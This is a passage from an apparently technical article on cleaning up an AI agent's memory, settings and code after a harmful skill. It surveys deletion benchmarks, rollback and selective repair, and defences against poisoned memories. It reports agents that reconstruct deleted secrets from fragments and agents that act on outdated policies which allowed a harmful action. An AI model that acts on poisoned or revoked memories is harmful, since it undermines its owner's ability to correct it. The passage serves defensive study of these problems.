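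Agents use existing memories to write new ones, so deleting one record may leave its content in others. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, finds that deletion usually changes one copy of a record and leaves the summaries derived from it. Some systems only rank old records lower over time, so the right request can still retrieve them.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested this with invented secrets. One copy of an agent received a private code, built a summary of its records and then deleted the message that contained the code. A matched copy never saw the code. When asked for the code in a single direct question, the first copy gave it exactly for 68% of 200 profiles, and for 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar wording. The second copy never gave it. The summary joined the records word for word, so this result shows only that an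 agent will use a surviving copy of deleted text.

Their second experiment is more informative. No remaining record contained the whole code, but separate records held its three parts, and the agent knew the rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. The rate fell to zero when the researchers removed every summary or part derived from the deleted message, and also when only one part was missing. Advice may be harder to disable by removing one part, because an agent can act on half of a recommendation.

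*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) tests how widely an owner would have to delete. The researchers planted 35 secrets in long conversations, from which a small language model wrote 967 summaries and facts. They then used three methods to delete the messages that held the secrets, and searched what was left for the secrets or their topics.

| What they deleted | Items deleted | Secrets that left a trace |
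|---|---|---|
| Only the 35 messages | 35 | 22 |
| Also memories linked to them by similar content | 56 | 3 |
| Also every memory written with one of them, or something derived from one, in view | 526 | 0 |

Linking memories by similarity failed for three secrets, where the model had merged the message into a summary. The widest rule caught these because a model cannot copy from a message it has not seen, directly or through another memory. But it also removed about half of the 967 derived memories. Even this rule fails if a remaining message contains the same information, which is likely for advice that an agent has followed for months.

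The cost depends on how much text the model reads each time it writes a memory. If a memory draws on f messages and the owner deletes a random share p of all messages, the memory survives only if none of its f sources is among them. The chance of that is about

(1 − p)^f

With p at 1%, a memory drawn from four messages survives 96% of the time, and one drawn from 100 messages 37% of the time. Experiments with a larger model fit this formula fairly well. Deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, and 3.8% when it wrote facts from four messages at a time.

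Rebuilding the lost memories from the surviving messages recovered most of their value. The agent answered questions about the conversations and was scored on word overlap with the correct answers. With whole-session summaries, its score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the 1% deletion and rose to 27.9 after rebuilding.

These experiments deleted messages at random. Sessions that used a skill would tend to cluster around certain kinds of work, so removing them might affect fewer summaries. But a popular skill could have loaded in far more than 1% of sessions, and at 10% deletion, no whole-session summary survived in the larger model's tests.

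### Full rollback and selective repair

Full rollback restores the agent's entire persistent state from a snapshot, a dated copy made before the skill was installed. This removes any summary the agent has written since then, even if nobody recorded what the summary was based on. It also discards everything useful the agent has learned or produced since the snapshot.

Selective repair keeps the useful work but depends on records of origin. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also covers learned skills and tool procedures. It first withdraws everything derived from a bad source, then rebuilds what it can and restores only the items that pass validation. In systems that did not repair derived items, exposure to invalid memories was 69.8% to 94.3%. With complete records of origin, the method reduced it to zero. It recovered 91.1% to 94.3% of the valid items that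 rebuilding everything would have recovered, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

Real agents seldom have complete records. *MemTX* (2026) describes a similar design that never repairs a derived memory if its origin was not recorded. The design also cannot reverse some actions, such as a refund that has gone through, and can only log them.

An owner can choose between rollback and selective repair separately for settings, code and memory. Settings change rarely, so it makes sense to restore the old file and redo the few changes the owner recognises. A code base may contain months of wanted features, so the owner will usually have to repair the faults one by one. For memory, the choice depends on how long ago the skill was installed. Rollback loses a day's notes after one day but half a year's after six months, and by then selective repair is also less reliable because the agent has had more time to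 base new memories on earlier ones.

The repairs also depend on one another. If the owner restores the agent's memory but leaves insecure connections in the repository, the agent may copy them again and save new memories of doing so.

### Hiding or rewriting a doubtful memory

An owner who is unsure about a memory can quarantine it, which keeps the record but prevents the agent from reading it. Marking the record as invalid may not be enough. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems with an outdated policy that allowed a harmful action and a current policy that forbade it. Graphiti with its normal settings and Mem0 with its usual filter switched off both returned the outdated policy, although it was visibly marked as no longer applicable, and ranked it above the current policy in every scenario.

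| Protection in these two set-ups | Trials in which the agent took the harmful action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the action the agent chose | 18.1% |
| A filter that withholds marked records | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the text the agent received did not show which policy was outdated. A line in AGENTS.md telling the agent to ignore a removed skill's advice would probably have the same weakness, because the agent's notes may not show where the advice came from.

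Entering a correction into the memory system in ordinary prose is also unreliable. When Shen and colleagues did this in nine scenarios, Mem0, langmem and cognee never marked the old policy as invalid. Graphiti marked it in four scenarios, and Zep, which uses the same engine, in six. But Zep did not pass the mark on to the application, so no filter could use it.

Rewriting a memory can preserve its useful content. DriftGuard, the detector described earlier, has a language model rewrite each flagged memory before the agent uses it. Pan and colleagues tested this against three attacks on three sets of tasks. The attacks succeeded in 20% to 77% of cases without a defence and in 3% to 6% with DriftGuard, and the agents completed more of their tasks in all nine combinations of attack and task set. But when they set the threshold so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory, task success collapsed.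 They compared DriftGuard with three other defences, but not with deleting the flagged memories.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses weak cues to expose poisoned memories so that the agent can selectively forget them. It reports that a group of collaborating agents completed 92.96% of tasks under attack. Like DriftGuard, it targets planted memories rather than gradual drift.

### One recovery from start to finish

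Suppose an owner installed the skill for internal web services six months ago and has just noticed that its example turns off certificate checks. They have a snapshot from the day before installation that includes the repository. The figures in this example are invented.

The owner first freezes the agent by stopping its sessions, hooks and scheduled jobs, then copies its current state, the logs and the exact version of the skill. The copy preserves the evidence and lets the owner reverse a mistaken repair. The owner does not ask the agent to clean its own memory, because it would have to read the bad notes and might store them again. Saleh and colleagues observed something similar with Qwen2.5-7B. When it had recovered the deleted code, writing the code back into memory raised later recall from 64 to 76 out of 76. The other two models showed little or no gain.

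Next, the owner compares the current state with the snapshot.

| Place | Changes since the snapshot | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 9 new lines | removes 2 about internal services |
| Settings | 3 changes, including an unfamiliar hook | restores the old file and redoes 2 changes |
| Memory | 240 new notes | quarantines all of them, then releases 170 |
| Learned skills | 1 new skill | withdraws it and relearns it from clean runs |
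| Code | 60 new connections to services | repairs 23 |

The memory system recorded what the agent had read when it wrote each note. According to these records, 70 of the 240 notes came from sessions that loaded the skill or read an affected note. The owner releases the other notes and keeps these 70 in quarantine. After reading them, the owner writes new notes for 15 useful facts, such as the address of the payroll service, without copying the old instructions on how to connect.

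The owner searches the code for the setting that disables the check and finds it in 12 places. One is a shared function that handles 10 connections, so correcting the 12 places repairs 21 connections. The owner then tests every new connection against a server with an invalid certificate and finds two more that skip the check in a different way. They keep this test in the project to catch the practice if it returns.

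Finally, the owner reruns the baseline tasks without the skill, using today's model on disposable copies of the snapshot and the repaired state. Each state gets 320 tasks, the number calculated earlier for a 6-point residue. The agent makes 16 insecure choices (5.0%) with the snapshot and 18 (5.6%) with the repaired state.

The estimated residue is 0.6 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, which rules out a residue of 6 points but not one of 3 or 4. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,900 runs on each state. Any remaining difference could also come from six months of ordinary work.

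Even if the rate had stayed near 11%, some of the repairs might have been worthwhile, because a single remaining copy of the advice could keep the rate up.

### When no snapshot exists

An owner without a snapshot can still recover some of the history. Version control keeps old copies of the code and of any standing instruction files stored with it. A backup may contain the old settings. The owner can also search the agent's files for distinctive phrases from the skill's text, although this will miss paraphrases.

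Dates at least separate memories written before installation from those written after it. An early version of a guard built by Shen and colleagues used the order of search results to decide which of two conflicting memories was older. On a system that supplied no dates, it hid the current policy and kept the outdated one, and the rate of harmful actions rose from 0% to 100%. They changed the guard to keep both memories and report the conflict when it cannot establish which is older.

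The owner also lacks the agent's original state, so they can't rerun the baseline on it. A newly installed agent could be used instead, but it lacks everything the owner deliberately taught the old one. If the new agent makes insecure choices in 4% of tasks and the old one in 11%, the 7-point difference combines what the skill left behind with the effects of the owner's own instructions and ordinary work.

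The owner may still be able to find where the problem is by testing copies of the old agent with an empty memory, a minimal AGENTS.md or an earlier version of the code. If the rate falls from 11% to 6% when the memory is empty, the notes are contributing to the problem. That justifies repairing the memory, even if the owner never learns whether the skill was responsible for the notes.

### Preparing before installation

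Several of these difficulties are easier to prevent than to repair. VirusTotal recommends making standing instruction files read-only by default, monitoring them for changes and reviewing each change as if it were code. An installer or agent then has to ask for permission to change AGENTS.md, but a person must also approve every useful addition.

Recording the sources of each memory can take little work. Ameur and colleagues added this to Mem0 in about 140 lines of code, by noting which messages and memories the model saw each time it wrote something. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes similar records for conversations, so that deleting a message also removes text in other sessions that rephrased or reused it. For skills, the record should also include the name, date and hash of every skill in the context. Otherwise the record would link a memory to a session but not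 to the skill that influenced the memory.

Writing memories from a few messages at a time also limits how far a later deletion spreads. Answers were no worse in Ameur and colleagues' tests with the small model, where four-message windows scored 24.1 and whole-session summaries scored 12.9. But the facts written from short windows were also more likely to contain the planted secrets word for word, so it is more important to keep accurate records of where each fact came from.

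Controls on what enters memory can help, but the evidence from tests is narrow. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that refused to store a deleted code again. It blocked every such attempt but left existing copies readable. It also recognised only the exact text, so paraphrased advice would get through. Deng and colleagues make two proposals, which they did not test. One is a broader filter that would check each new memory for contradictions, policy violations and hidden instructions. The other is to take regular snapshots with hashes, so that an agent could verify an earlier state and return to it.

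A hash can show that a snapshot has not changed since it was taken, but the snapshot may already contain drift. If an owner keeps only the last four weekly copies and notices a problem three months after installing a skill, every copy will date from after the installation. The owner should keep the snapshot from before each installation while the skill is in use and for some time afterwards. They should also keep dated versions of the skill, which pinning makes easier to identify.

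### Readable files and model weights

Most residue sits in files that people can read, so an owner can compare AGENTS.md with last month's copy, delete one line and run the agent again without it. Training leaves no such line to delete, because it spreads each example's influence across a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Researchers in machine unlearning try to remove the influence of chosen data from trained models, and some test whether the deleted information can still be extracted.

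The main advantage of files over model weights is that undoing one change while keeping the others is much easier in a list of instructions than in billions of numbers. A developer who has saved an earlier copy of a model's weights can restore it exactly, just as an agent's owner can restore a snapshot.

This advantage shrinks the more the advice is reworded. A comparison immediately finds a skill's sentence that was copied unchanged into AGENTS.md. If the agent has paraphrased the sentence in a memory, the comparison still shows that the note is new, but only a record of the note's sources can connect it to the skill. Several notes may also together support a practice that none of them states, much as the models in *AfterDeleteBench* assembled a code from its parts.

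Code is even harder to clean up. Version control shows every changed line, so someone can search for a disabled certificate check, but it can't show an input check that the agent never wrote. To find what is missing, the owner has to know what should be there or test how the program behaves. Developers also rely on testing when they try to remove a habit from a trained model.

Even then, an agent's owner can usually isolate parts of the system in ways that a model's weights do not allow. They can run the agent without its memory or on last year's code and see which change restores the original behaviour. If nothing else works, they can start again with an empty agent and a repaired repository, losing only what the old agent had learned.
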